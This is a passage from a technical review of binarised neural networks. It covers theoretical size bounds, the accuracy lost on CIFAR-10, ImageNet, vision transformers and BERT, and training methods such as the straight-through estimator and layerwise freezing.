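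If the layout allows only one connection between any two neurons, the designer can instead copy the neuron that produces x₁. Park and colleagues suggest copying neurons to get weights that a layer's number format can't represent. They add that this may not work in the first layer, since designers don't usually duplicate a network's inputs.

Copying neurons adds many connections in a fully connected network, because every neuron in the next layer receives input from every copy. The doubling trick that imitated missing connections extends to integer weights from −M to M. It takes 2M copies of each neuron, whose weights of ±1 can add up to any even number from −2M to 2M. Each layer becomes 2M times as wide, so the number of connections between two layers grows by a factor of 4M². Ternary weights need four times as many connections. Four-bit weights between −7 and 7 need 196 times as many, which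 at one bit each take 49 times the storage.

Some neurons need far larger weights than that. One example is a neuron that reads two 32-bit numbers, A and B, and fires if A ≥ B. The natural choice is to weight each bit of A by its place value (1, 2, 4 and so on up to 2³¹) and each bit of B by the negative of its place value. Reproducing these weights by repetition takes about 8.6 billion connections, and any other choice of integer weights would still take at least 4.3 billion. Johan Håstad showed in *On the Size of Weights for Threshold Gates* (1994) that some neurons with n binary inputs need even larger weights, of about n^(n/2), give or take a factor that is only exponential in n. This is close to the largest that any such neuron can need.

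### What an extra layer buys

If the comparison of A and B is spread over several layers, it needs only 96 neurons and 686 connections. A is less than B exactly when B has a 1 and A has a 0 at some position, and at no higher position does A have a 1 where B has a 0. The first layer checks each pair of bits for both of these patterns. The second layer has one neuron per position, which combines the result there with the results from the higher positions. The output neuron fires if no neuron in the second layer does. All of these operations are ANDs and ORs with some inputs negated, so weights of +1 and −1 are enough.

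Mikael Goldmann, Håstad and Alexander Razborov proved a general result of this kind in *Majority Gates vs. General Weighted Threshold Gates* (1992). For any threshold network with a fixed number of layers and weights of any size, a network with one more layer and only unit weights can compute the same function with at most a polynomial increase in size. The exponential increase in size from replacing large weights with unit weights therefore comes from keeping the number of layers the same.

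The theorem shows that the binarised network need only be polynomially larger, which rules out exponential growth but doesn't guarantee that the network will fit on the chip. Squaring the number of connections, for example, counts as polynomial growth, and would take a network from a million connections to a trillion.

It also assumes Boolean activations, so every neuron outputs a single bit. It therefore compares binarised networks with networks that have real weights but binary activations. An ordinary real-valued network has many-bit activations, so copying it exactly still requires building each multiplication out of gates.

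Multiplying two unsigned 8-bit numbers by binary long multiplication takes 64 ANDs and 56 adders. The three-neuron parity network described earlier already works as an adder, because the output of one of its hidden neurons is the carry with its sign reversed. In total the multiplication takes 232 binarised neurons and 608 connections. Fewer are needed when one number is a fixed weight, since its zero bits drop out, but copying 8-bit arithmetic this way still takes tens or hundreds of connections per weight. This number doesn't increase as the network grows. Some of the connections are there only to reproduce every rounding error, which a classifier hardly needs.

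### Settling for an approximation

If a small error is acceptable, the theoretical increase in size can be much smaller. Yukun Ding and colleagues, in *On the Universal Approximability and Complexity Bounds of Quantized ReLU Neural Networks* (2018), consider ReLU networks that approximate smooth functions to within an error ε. Restricting the weights to a few values multiplies the number of weights by at most the order of log⁵(1/ε). The number of weights itself grows like a power of 1/ε, so this factor becomes unimportant as ε shrinks, but at an ordinary precision of ε = 0.01 it is about 2,000, before any constants. The activations in these networks also remain real numbers.

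Redfern, Zhu and Newquist (2020), in *BCNN*, outline a construction that shows why a binary network might need extra neurons. They approximate a curve by a row of narrow rectangles. A real-valued network can set the height of each rectangle with one weight. Their binary network has to stack rectangles of height 1 and scale the total at the end, so 99 rectangles with 100 possible heights may take up to 9,900 branches. They conclude that a binary network will tend to need more channels than a real-valued one of similar accuracy. That seems plausible, but the argument concerns only one way of building the network and doesn't rule out another that needs fewer branches.

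Park and colleagues count the parameters in their own construction, for quantised weights in general. The construction is again a lookup table with one entry for each possible input, so an input of three 8-bit numbers (a single colour pixel) requires about 16.6 million entries. If some error is allowed, one entry can cover a block of neighbouring inputs, but the number of blocks still grows exponentially with the number of inputs. The table would grow the same way with real weights, so the count is little help in estimating how much larger a binarised network must be.

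### Random binary codes

In *G-Net*, Aghasi, Pourmand and colleagues (2025) train a small real-valued network, then use a random procedure to convert it into a wide binary one. They bound the error this conversion introduces, and their method uses no lookup tables.

The conversion works one layer at a time. It draws N random planes through the origin and encodes the layer's input as N bits, each recording which side of one plane the input lies on. It encodes each neuron's weights in the same way. Two vectors at an angle θ lie on opposite sides of a random plane with probability θ/π, so the number of matching bits gives an estimate of the angle between the weights and the input. At 60°, for example, a third of the bits differ and the average product of the ±1 codes is 1/3, whereas the real-valued calculation (with vectors of length 1) gives cos 60° = 1/2. This distortion is always the same,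 so Aghasi and colleagues include it in the activation function during training, and the binary network then needs no correction.

For a layer with n outputs, they prove that a code length N of order n log n/ε² keeps the total error below ε with high probability. If the outputs must be binary too, N has to be larger by a factor of order log²n/ℓ², where ℓ is the smallest absolute value of any weighted sum in the layer. N grows as ℓ shrinks because a small error can flip the sign of a sum near zero.

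Aghasi and colleagues' theorem for whole networks is weaker. The errors of successive layers add up instead of multiplying, but only if every layer roughly preserves the distances between its inputs. They prove that random weight matrices with many more rows than columns are likely to do this, but the proof doesn't cover trained matrices. Part of the bound also stays the same however large N becomes, and the theorem covers only a simplified network whose layers don't have binary outputs.

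The codes save memory only if the layer is large or high precision is unnecessary. A layer with n inputs and m outputs takes (m + n)N bits when the random planes are binary as well, against mnF bits for ordinary weights of F bits each. With 512 inputs and 512 outputs, the binary layer uses as much memory as an 8-bit one when N = 2,048. The random error in each output is about 1/√N, here 0.02, which is typically dozens of times larger than the error from rounding the weights to 8 bits. Making the random error ten times smaller takes a code a hundred times as long, whereas each bit added to an ordinary number format halves the rounding error.

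Networks converted in this way reached 99.2% on MNIST and 81% on CIFAR-10. These networks were not fully binarised, because their layers passed on whole numbers. A version with binary outputs throughout reached 98.4% on MNIST. Aghasi and colleagues measured the loss of accuracy against their own small real-valued networks, which had at most three convolutional layers, so the results are evidence that the conversion preserves accuracy, but not that 81% is a good score on CIFAR-10. The fully binary network still scored above 95% on MNIST with 35% of its weights flipped at random. This robustness is useful on unreliable hardware and indicates how much redundancy the long codes contain.

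### The missing ingredient is the data

These bounds don't depend on any property of photographs or sentences. Shannon's result is about typical truth tables, which have no pattern to exploit, whereas a useful image classifier gives similar answers for similar images. Storage capacity is about random labels, and learning some of these doesn't help predict the rest, so a neuron that memorises fewer of them may classify new photographs just as well.

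The necessary increase in size is provably small for one neuron memorising random labels, and binary weights even reduce the total storage. For networks that already have binary activations, the increase is polynomial if a layer can be added, but can be exponential if the number of layers is fixed. These theorems don't show whether the increase is large or small for recognising images or predicting text, so researchers have had to measure it by training binarised networks of different sizes.

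## How much accuracy is lost when a standard network is binarised?

With recent methods, binarising a standard network lowers its accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 1 to 4 percentage points. On ImageNet, the drop for ResNet-18, the architecture researchers have binarised most often, was 27 points in 2016. It has since fallen to between 1 and 8 points, depending on how researchers train the network and what they add to it. Vision transformers, a newer kind of network, still lose 10 points or more on ImageNet.

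### Small images

The first binarised networks appeared nearly as accurate as ordinary ones. In 2016, Courbariaux and colleagues tested two implementations, which misclassified 10.15% and 11.40% of CIFAR-10's test images, compared with 7.62% to 11.68% for the ordinary networks they listed. On SVHN, a set of colour photographs of digits, the binarised networks had errors of 2.53% and 2.80%, compared with 1.69% to 2.47% for the ordinary networks. The ordinary networks had different layouts, but the paper also compares a binarised network with a 32-bit version of itself on CIFAR-10. The training curves show the binarised network finishing nearly as accurate as the 32-bit version.

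All of these CIFAR-10 results come from networks trained without data augmentation, the practice of adding altered copies of the images, such as shifted or mirrored ones, to the training set. This may have favoured the binarised networks. A large network that sees only the original images tends to memorise them, and Courbariaux and colleagues suggest that binarisation adds noise that helps to reduce this memorisation.

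Later comparisons have higher baselines and show a clearer loss. *SURGE* compares several methods on CIFAR-10, where the real-valued VGG-Small network scores 94.1%. Binarised versions score between 89.8%, with the 2016 XNOR-Net method, and 92.5%, with *SURGE*'s own method. With the latter, ResNet-18 drops from 94.8% to 93.1%. ResNet-20, which has only about 270,000 weights to ResNet-18's 11 million, drops further, from 92.1% to 88.0%. One of the earliest methods left it at 79.3%.

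### ImageNet, and the cost of binary activations

Rastegari and colleagues ran the first ImageNet tests of binarised networks, also in 2016, and found large losses. Their XNOR-Net version of ResNet-18 scored about 18 points lower than the real-valued network. Their version of AlexNet scored 44.2%, which was 16.3 points higher than they got with Courbariaux and colleagues' method. But *1 bit is all we need* (2025) lists 41.8% for the earlier method on AlexNet, which would reduce the difference to 2.4 points. The two results for the earlier method are about 14 points apart, so a published loss also reflects how well researchers trained the binarised network.

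In *WRPN*, Mishra, Nurvitadhi and colleagues at Intel (2017) then measured the effects of weight and activation precision separately. They trained AlexNet from scratch at many combinations of precision, with the same settings and number of passes through the data each time. They left the first and last layers at 32 bits. They also tried a version with twice as many filters per layer, which covers a case missing from the main experiment.

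| Activations | Weights | AlexNet, top-1 | Double-width AlexNet, top-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 32-bit | 57.2% | 60.5% |
| 32-bit | 1-bit | 56.8% | not tested |
| 1-bit | 32-bit | not tested | 52.0% |
| 1-bit | 1-bit | 44.2% | 48.3% |

At the standard width, binarising the weights lowered accuracy by 0.4 points, and then binarising the activations lowered it by another 12.6. The second loss could have been larger because the network had less spare capacity after the first step, but the activations also accounted for the larger loss in the double-width network, where they were binarised first. There, binarising the activations lowered accuracy by 8.5 points and then binarising the weights lowered it by another 3.7. Binarising the activations therefore does more harm in either order, although binarising the weights does more harm when the activations are already binary.

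A plausible reason is that weights are the same for every image, so training can choose their signs together and let the error in one offset the error in another. Activations change with every image, and each neuron can pass only one bit to the next layer, so the strength of its response is lost.

The 12.6-point drop probably overstates the effect of going down to one bit. With 32-bit weights, 8-bit activations lowered AlexNet's accuracy to 54.3%, and 4-bit activations did not lower it further (54.4%). If the number of levels were the cause of this loss, 4 bits should have been worse than 8. Mishra and colleagues' method also clips every activation to the range from 0 to 1, which may account for the first three points of the drop.

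A deeper network, ResNet-34, had a similar total loss. Its accuracy fell from 73.59% to 60.54% when all layers except the first and last were binarised and the baseline's training settings were kept. The binarised ResNet-34 was still more accurate than the real-valued AlexNet, so architecture mattered more than number format in that comparison.

### ResNet-18 from 2016 to 2026

The real-valued ResNet-18 scores 69.6% on ImageNet in most of these papers. The table follows its binarised versions.

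| Year | Method | Top-1 | Loss in points | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | First binarised networks | 42.2% | 27.4 | |
| 2016 | XNOR-Net | 51.2% | 18.4 | Real-valued scales for the binary filters |
| 2018 | Bi-Real Net | 56.4% | 13.2 | A real-valued shortcut around every binary convolution |
| 2020 | ReActNet | 65.9% | 3.7 | Learned thresholds and a new activation function |
| 2022 | BNext-18 | 68.4% | 1.2 | Small branches that rescale each layer's output |
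| 2026 | *SURGE*, one-stage | 62.0% | 7.6 | A real-valued helper branch, used only in training |
| 2026 | *SURGE*, two-stage | 66.7% | 2.9 | The same, after a first stage of training |

*Join the High Accuracy Club on ImageNet with A Binary Neural Network* (Guo, Bethge and colleagues, 2022) reports the smallest loss. On CIFAR-10 its BNext-18 reaches 93.6%, also 1.2 points below the real-valued network. But the two ImageNet networks differ in more than their number format. BNext-18 has extra branches that the original ResNet-18 lacks, and it was trained to reproduce the scores that a teacher, the larger real-valued network ResNet-34, gives to every label.

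Using ResNet-34 as a teacher raised the accuracy of BNext-Tiny, a small network from the same family with a different layout, from 65.0% to 71.1%. Teachers also help real-valued networks. In *MEAL V2* (2020), Zhiqiang Shen and Marios Savvides used them to raise an ordinary ResNet-18 from 69.76% to 73.19%. Compared with that 73.19%, BNext-18's loss would be nearly five points. The comparison is rough because the teachers were different, but 1.2 points almost certainly underestimates the accuracy lost to binarisation.

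*SURGE* changes only how the network is trained, not the calculations the finished network performs, which explains why its results can be lower than BNext-18's four years earlier. Its tests on other tasks show again how much the measured loss depends on the baseline. In an object-detection test, its binarised detector had a mean average precision, the standard measure, of 77.0. *SURGE* reports that this beats the "raw" real-valued detector, which scored 76.4. However, the binarised detector includes some small changes to the layout, and the real-valued detector in the main comparison, apparently with the same changes, scored 78.8. On GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, binarising the language model BERT caused a much larger loss, lowering its average score from 83.9 to 72.0.

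BNext-L, the largest network in the BNext family, reached 80.57% on ImageNet and was the first binarised network to pass 80%. Guo and colleagues don't give the accuracy of a real-valued network with the same layout, so the accuracy lost to binarisation can't be calculated from this result. BNext-L's strongest teacher, the real-valued ConvNeXt-Tiny, scores 82.5%. Guo and colleagues count 64 binary operations as one ordinary operation, and by that count BNext-L needs less than a fifth of its teacher's computation.

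The memory saving is less impressive. BNext-L takes up 106 MB, nearly as much as ConvNeXt-Tiny's 114 MB, because it is a big network and parts of it have 32-bit weights. Reducing the precision of those parts brings it down to 48 MB with little loss of accuracy. But ConvNeXt-Tiny would need only about 29 MB if its weights were stored at 8 bits each.

### Vision transformers

A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and represents each patch by a list of numbers. Each layer updates a patch's numbers using a weighted average over all the patches. The weights in that average, called attention, depend on the image, so they behave like activations rather than trained weights. Binarised attention can no longer give one patch slightly more influence than another, because it can only include a patch or leave it out.

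Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report in *High-Fidelity Differential-information Driven Binary Vision Transformer* that a binarised transformer beat a real-valued one on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes. Their network, DIDB-ViT, uses the DeiT-Small layout and scored 72.3% after one stage of training and 76.3% after two, compared with 72.0% for the real-valued DeiT-Small.

The binarised network had a real-valued teacher, though, and with one-stage training and no teacher it scored 68.7%. It also has added parts that compare each patch with its neighbours, whereas plain transformers have to learn from data which patches are close together, and CIFAR-100 has only 50,000 training images. The baseline also looks weak, because in the same table the real-valued DeiT-Small scores 78.6% on Tiny-ImageNet, which has twice as many classes. The binarised version is about 16 points behind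 on that dataset.

On the full ImageNet, every binarised transformer that Gao and colleagues tested was much less accurate than its real-valued counterpart. *BHViT* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a second design, whose results are in the last two rows of the table.

| Layout | Real-valued | Binarised | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Tiny | 72.2% | 39.3% | 32.9 |
| DeiT-Small | 79.9% | 60.7% | 19.2 |
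| Swin-Tiny | 81.2% | 61.5% | 19.7 |
| BinaryViT | 79.9% | 68.4% | 11.5 |
| BHViT-Tiny | 78.5% | 64.0% | 14.5 |
| BHViT-Small | 79.3% | 68.4% | 10.9 |

The layouts with the smallest losses are those designed with binarisation in mind, though a loss of 11 points is still large. BinaryViT borrows features from convolutional networks, and BHViT uses convolutions in its first two stages and attention in the last two. This fits Constantinides's argument that part of the loss comes from choosing the layout first and binarising it afterwards.

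BHViT also relaxes the binary format where binarisation reduces accuracy most. It adds three binary attention matrices, so a patch's attention can be 0, 1, 2 or 3, which is a 2-bit value. Keeping the downsampling layers, which reduce the image's resolution, at full precision raises BHViT-Small's accuracy to 70.1%.

Newer designs vary in what they binarise. *BinaryAttention* (2026) uses one-bit queries and keys, the two sets of numbers that a transformer compares to work out attention. *BWTA* (2026) keeps the weights binary but gives activations three possible values, and reports much better accuracy than conventional binarisation on language models. This is consistent with Intel's results, where binarising activations reduced accuracy more than binarising weights did.

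### How binary are the best networks?

The accuracy gains since 2016 have come partly from adding higher-precision components. *BoolNet* (Guo, Bethge and colleagues, 2021) lists the common ones: real-valued scales, shortcuts, downsampling layers, activation functions and branches that rescale a layer's output. According to earlier work it cites, full-precision downsampling alone adds about 3.6 points of accuracy to a binarised ResNet-18. All eight binarised ResNet-18 results listed in the *BHViT* paper come from networks that use it. Guo and colleagues, several of whom later developed BNext, objected that such networks are "closer to mixed-precision neural networks" than to efficient binary ones.

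To find out what these components contribute, the researchers built a network that left out nearly all of them but kept the first and last layers at 32 bits. It scored 48.9% on ImageNet, 17 points below ReActNet. In a hardware simulation it used 0.61 millijoules per image, while ReActNet used 3.93. Some of the 17-point gap may be due to training, which lasted at most 90 passes through the data, and the researchers suspected that longer training would have helped.

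The full BoolNet design recovers about half of the loss. It compares each activation with several thresholds instead of one and passes on four bits. It also divides the filters into groups, so the number of weights hardly grows. In a simpler version of the network, this change raised accuracy from 48.6% to 52.2%, which is more evidence that binary activations are a bottleneck. BoolNet reached 57.6%, slightly higher than Bi-Real Net, and used 0.84 millijoules, less than a quarter of Bi-Real Net's energy. Its accuracy was still 12 points below that of the real-valued ResNet-18.

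One reply to the objection is that the extra components don't need 32 bits. In BNext, Guo and colleagues reduced the first and last layers to 8 bits, and the rescaling branches to 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations. BNext-L's accuracy fell only from 80.57% to 80.37%, and BNext-18's from 68.4% to 67.9%. More than 99.9% of the operations they count in BNext-L are binary, but the other parts took up more than half of its memory, and reducing their precision saved 58 of 106 MB.

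Operation counts miss the energy that a real-valued shortcut uses to move data. The shortcut adds almost no computation, which is another argument for keeping it and the reason DIDB-ViT does. The BNext operation counts leave out the remaining floating-point work as negligible. But a shortcut has to carry 32-bit numbers from layer to layer. In the BoolNet simulations, arithmetic accounted for only a small share of the energy, and most of it went on moving data in and out of memory.

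Speed measurements would help settle the matter, but Guo and colleagues had not tested BNext's speed on hardware when they published. Gao and colleagues timed DIDB-ViT on an ARM Cortex-A76, a processor core for mobile devices. It took 361 milliseconds per image, against 863 for a 32-bit version, which makes it 2.4 times as fast, whereas the operation count for DeiT-Small falls about thirtyfold. They attribute the shortfall to a lack of software optimised for binarised transformers, so better software may narrow it.

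## How much of the loss comes from training?

Training can account for a large part of the loss. In one experiment on CIFAR-10, changing only the training method raised the accuracy of a binarised 50-layer network from 51.5% to 69.5%, and a refinement of the new method later raised it to 78.6%. But these results came from a deliberately simple training recipe. The best recipes leave a much smaller loss, and nobody knows how much of that better training could remove.

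### The straight-through estimator, step by step

An ordinary network learns by gradient descent. After each batch of examples, the training program calculates a gradient for every weight, the rate at which the loss (a measure of how wrong the outputs are) changes as that weight changes. It then moves each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. A binary weight can't move slightly because it has only two possible values. The sign function also has a derivative of zero everywhere except at its jump, so the exact gradient would leave every weight unchanged.

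Courbariaux and colleagues got around this with the straight-through estimator, an earlier idea that most binarised networks still rely on. It keeps a real number between −1 and 1, the latent weight, behind every binary weight. Each training step goes as follows:

1. Take the sign of every latent weight to get the binary weights.
2. Run the examples forward through the network using the binary weights. Each neuron normalises its weighted sum and outputs the sign.
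3. Work backwards from the loss. At each neuron's sign function, pass the gradient through unchanged if the normalised sum was between −1 and 1, and replace it with zero otherwise.
4. Treat the gradient for each binary weight as if it were the gradient for the latent weight. Multiply it by the learning rate and subtract the result from the latent weight.
5. If the latent weight has gone beyond −1 or 1, set it back to that limit.

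The table shows two updates to one weight with a learning rate of 0.1. The gradient for the weight is the input multiplied by the gradient for the neuron's weighted sum.

| | First update | Second update |
|---|---|---|
| Latent weight before | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| Binary weight used | +1 | +1 |
| Input | +1 | −1 |
| Normalised sum | 0.4 (gradient passes) | −0.7 (gradient passes) |
| Gradient for the weighted sum | 0.5 | −0.6 |
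| Gradient for the weight | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Latent weight after | 0.08 − 0.05 = 0.03 | 0.03 − 0.06 = −0.03 |
| New binary weight | +1 | −1 |

The first update does not change the neuron's output, because the binary weight is still +1. The second flips the weight, which changes its contribution to the sum by 2. The latent weight is therefore a running total of the evidence for flipping. Gradients from single batches are noisy, and Courbariaux and colleagues kept the real-valued weights so that this noise could average out.

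Without the limit in step 5, latent weights could grow very large without changing the binary weights. A latent weight of 30 would need about 600 updates of 0.05 to change sign, compared with about 20 for one held at 1. Courbariaux and colleagues found that leaving out the cut-off in step 3 made the results significantly worse.

### Gradient mismatch

The substitute gradient is the derivative of a ramp that rises steadily from −1 to 1, but the neuron's output is a step. In the first update above, the normalised sum was 0.4 and the output was +1. Lowering the sum by 0.1 would not change the output, although the substitute gradient implies that the output would fall by 0.1. The output stays at +1 until the sum falls below zero, and then drops by 2.

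Researchers call this error gradient mismatch. It builds up in deep networks because each layer's gradient depends on the gradients of the layers after it.

Binary activations cause more of this trouble than binary weights do. In a network where only the weights are binary, the gradient reaches early layers through weights of +1 or −1 and ordinary activation functions, which need not block it. Only the last step, from a binary weight to its latent weight, needs a substitute gradient. If the activations are binary too, every path back crosses a sign function at each layer, unless a shortcut bypasses it. Without a shortcut, the exact gradient is zero for all the earlier layers, and the estimator has to replace the sign function's derivative at every layer.

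### Freezing the network one layer at a time

*Layerwise Progressive Freezing Enables STE-Free Training of Deep Binary Neural Networks* (Smith and Islam, January 2026) tested a method that avoids the substitute gradient. The layers to be binarised start with real-valued weights and with activations that follow the ramp. The method then converts them to binary, or freezes them, one layer at a time from input to output. A frozen weight or activation takes the sign of its underlying value and receives no gradient. The rest of the layer receives the exact gradient of the function it currently computes.

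The share of a layer's values that are frozen grows with the cube of the time elapsed in its turn, so an eighth are frozen halfway through and all are frozen at the end. At every step the method picks 1% of the values at random and resets whether they are frozen, so a weight that froze with an unhelpful sign may get another chance to change. The layers after the current one are still real-valued, which gives the gradient a clear path back from the loss.

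Smith and Islam compared freezing with straight-through training on three ResNets. Both methods used the same network layouts, data, optimiser and constant learning rate, and kept the first, last and downsampling layers at full precision. Neither used a teacher network or extra scaling factors. On CIFAR-10, both trained for 200 passes through the data. Straight-through training reached 77.8% accuracy with the 18-layer ResNet-18 but only 51.5% with the 50-layer ResNet-50, while freezing reached 80.9% and 69.5%.

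Both methods produce the same kind of network, with binary weights and activations in the same places, so any weights that freezing produced were also available to straight-through training. At least 18 points of the ResNet-50's accuracy loss under straight-through training came from the training itself, because freezing produced weights that scored 18 points higher. The experiment doesn't show how much higher the best possible weights would score.

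Accuracy on the training images also suggests that some of the loss comes from training. On CIFAR-100, the straight-through ResNet-50 classified only 28.8% of its training images correctly, so overfitting doesn't explain its poor test accuracy of 26.7%. With freezing, the network classified 54.6% of the training images and 40.2% of the test images correctly.

*Layerwise Progressive Freezing* (Smith and Islam, June 2026) combined the two methods. Layers still freeze in order, but frozen values receive the straight-through gradient instead of no gradient. The combination gave the best result in every case below.

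| Dataset | Network | Straight-through | Freezing | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 77.8% | 80.9% | 86.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-34 | 61.5% | 76.0% | 82.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50 | 51.5% | 69.5% | 78.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | 49.1% | 53.8% | 58.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-34 | 33.7% | 39.8% | 47.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-50 | 26.7% | 40.2% | 46.5% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-18 | 41.9% | 39.5% | 45.5% |
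| ImageNet | ResNet-34 | 37.0% | 39.7% | 48.1% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 30.8% | 34.2% | 48.5% |

On ImageNet, freezing alone raised the accuracy of the two deeper networks by about 3 points each but lowered that of ResNet-18. The January abstract reports a gain of 1.3 points for ResNet-18, which contradicts the paper's results. The combined method gained 17.7 points with ResNet-50 and was the only one of the three methods whose ImageNet accuracy rose with depth.

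It also helped outside image recognition. Smith and Islam binarised the feed-forward layers of the language model BERT and trained it to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. Straight-through training scored 50.9%, about the same as guessing. Freezing scored 79.0% and the combined method 82.8%.

### Are blocked gradients the cause?

To test whether binary activations were blocking the gradient, Smith and Islam changed the order of freezing on CIFAR-100. Freezing from output to input puts binary activations between the loss and all the layers still to be trained. With this order, ResNet-18 scored 28.4% instead of 53.8%, and ResNet-50 scored 8.6% instead of 40.0%. Freezing all layers gradually at the same time gave 53.2% and 35.9%. Binary-weight networks scored between 65% and 71% whatever the order.

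Straight-through training also works much better when only the weights are binary. On CIFAR-10, the binary-weight ResNet-50 reached 88.3% accuracy, nearly 37 points more than the fully binarised version.

Smith and Islam also tried freezing only the weights, with straight-through gradients for the activations, and the results fit the explanation less neatly. ResNet-18 scored 55.8% on CIFAR-100, slightly better than with both frozen, so much of the gain in this shallower network seems to come from handling the weights better. ResNet-50 scored 35.6%, worse than with both frozen. In June they acknowledged that their experiments are consistent with blocked gradients but don't isolate them as the cause. They also ran each experiment only once, so differences of a point or two mean little.

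### How weak was the straight-through baseline?

The simple recipe keeps the comparison clean, but it also makes the straight-through results poor. When Smith and Islam added a refinement called OvSW, straight-through training reached 91.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10, higher than either of their own methods. Adding OvSW to freezing reduced accuracy to 9.85%, chance level.

The learning rate doesn't explain the gap between the two methods. On CIFAR-100, with the best of four learning rates, ResNet-18 reached 48.9% accuracy with straight-through training and 54.2% with freezing. Longer training narrowed the gap for ResNet-18, but the straight-through ResNet-50 remained less accurate throughout.

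Changing the layout made a bigger difference. The real-valued shortcuts in Bi-Real Net let gradients bypass the sign functions. Its 34-layer version reached 55.8% on CIFAR-100 with straight-through training, compared with 33.7% for the plain ResNet-34, although it also trained for longer and at a lower learning rate. Freezing raised this to 59.1%. For the 18-layer version, the two methods were almost equal, and straight-through training was 4 points better when both started from a trained real-valued network. Some of the apparent training problem therefore depends on the layout, since a network is easier to train when its layout lets gradients through.

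Smith and Islam give a numerical accuracy for only one real-valued network, ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, which scores 71.1%. Binarising it loses 22.0 points with straight-through training, 17.3 with freezing and 13.1 with both, so better training recovered about 40% of the loss. On CIFAR-10, the binarised ResNet-18 in *SURGE* used a stronger training recipe and scored 15 points more than Smith and Islam's straight-through version. Most of that gap probably comes from training, though the networks may also differ in small ways.

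### A branch that changes only the gradients

*SURGE* keeps the straight-through estimator and corrects it. During training, it pairs each binary layer with a real-valued layer of the same size. It adds the real-valued layer's output to the binary layer's output and then subtracts it, which leaves the forward pass unchanged. For example, if the binary layer outputs 2 and the real-valued layer outputs 0.7, the result is 2 + 0.7 − 0.7 = 2.

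During the backward pass, the program treats the subtracted copy as a constant, so the gradient flows through the added copy as though the real-valued layer contributed to the output. This second gradient reaches the earlier layers along with the straight-through gradient, including at activations where the straight-through gradient has been set to zero.

The correction has to be small. If g_b is the straight-through gradient and g_a the one from the real-valued branch, the program passes back

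g_b + λg_a, where λ = η × (length of g_b)/(length of g_a).

The correction is then always η times as long as the straight-through gradient, and the best results came with η = 0.01. A fixed λ that was too large lowered accuracy by up to 17.7 points.

For ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, the full method raised accuracy from 87.4% to 88.0%. Correcting only the gradients that the cut-off removes gave 87.7%, and correcting only the remaining gradients gave 87.6%. Both kinds of error evidently matter a little, but the training recipe was already good, and the full correction recovered only 0.6 of the 4.7 points lost.

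### Training without latent weights

*BOLD* (Nguyen, Ocampo and colleagues, 2024) trains binary weights without latent weights. For each binary weight, it calculates a signal that is positive if changing the weight from −1 to +1 would raise the loss, and negative if it would lower it. It adds up these signals over successive batches. When the total has the same sign as the weight, the weight's current value is raising the loss, so *BOLD* flips the weight and resets the total to zero.

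The running total is still a number stored for each weight, and it serves much the same purpose as a latent weight. *Navigating the Boolean Hypercube* (Tran, 2026) cites earlier work that interpreted latent weights as inertia, meaning that their size only determines how much evidence it takes to flip the binary weight. The worked example above fits this description.

The main benefit of removing latent weights is that training uses less energy. Nguyen and colleagues estimated that a training step for ResNet-18 on ImageNet would use 4% to 9% of the energy of a real-valued one, depending on the chip. At the standard width, the network reached 51.8% accuracy, hardly better than XNOR-Net in 2016 and 18 points below the real-valued network. Latent weights therefore don't seem to be the main source of the accuracy loss.

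### Learning from a teacher

Training a network with a teacher, as Guo and colleagues did with BNext, is called distillation. For a photograph of a husky, an ordinary label gives only the right answer, and all wrong answers count equally. A teacher's scores also show that the photograph looks more like a wolf than a teapot, so the student gets more information from every image.

Nguyen and colleagues measured the effect of distillation on a binarised ResNet-18 with four times the usual number of filters. It scored 66.9% on ImageNet without a teacher and 70.0% with a real-valued ResNet-34 as its teacher, just above the 69.7% of the standard real-valued ResNet-18. But the standard network had no teacher, and the binarised network gained about as much from its teacher as Shen and Savvides's ordinary ResNet-18 had. Distillation is a good way to get an accurate binarised network, but this gain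 is weak evidence that binarisation made the network hard to train.

### Good weights can exist and still be hard to find

Finding binary weights is difficult even for a single neuron. If some set of real weights labels every training pattern correctly, linear programming can find it efficiently. With binary weights, the same task is intractable in the worst case, as Baldassi, Ingrosso and colleagues (2015) point out in *Subdominant Dense Clusters Allow for Simple Learning and High Computational Performance*. Nguyen (2023), in *Boolean Variation and Boolean Logic BackPropagation*, cites a proof that training even a one-layer network with low-precision weights is NP-hard. This means that a fast method that worked in every case would also solve a huge class of problems for which computer scientists believe no fast method exists.

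Worst cases may be rare in practice. Blum and Rivest proved in 1988 that training three threshold neurons with real weights is NP-complete, yet people train real-valued networks every day. Random patterns are a better guide to the typical case. Gong and Li (2026) proved in *Strong freezing in binary perceptron models* that, for random patterns, almost all of a binary neuron's solutions are isolated, so moving from one of them to any other solution requires flipping at least a fixed fraction of the weights.

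In Gong and Li's explanation, a solution only just classifies some patterns correctly, and the number of these patterns grows like the square root of the number of weights. A neuron with 10,000 weights has roughly a hundred of them. Flipping one weight shifts every pattern's sum by 2, up or down, so each of these patterns has a substantial chance of ending up on the wrong side of the threshold. If that chance is a half, the probability that all hundred stay correct is about 1 in 2¹⁰⁰. A search that flips a few weights at a time therefore provides little indication that it is close to such a solution.

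Even so, some simple algorithms do find solutions. Baldassi and colleagues list four that store between 0.69 and 0.75 random patterns per weight, not far below the limit of 0.83. Using methods from statistical physics, they calculated that a tiny minority of solutions lie in dense clusters, where many nearby settings of the weights also work. The solutions found by the algorithms had many such neighbours. In tests where another binary neuron supplied the labels, they also made fewer mistakes on new patterns than typical solutions do. The 2016 paper *Learning may need only a few bits of synaptic precision* reports the same arrangement of solutions for weights with more than two values, so isolated solutions aren't unique to one-bit weights.

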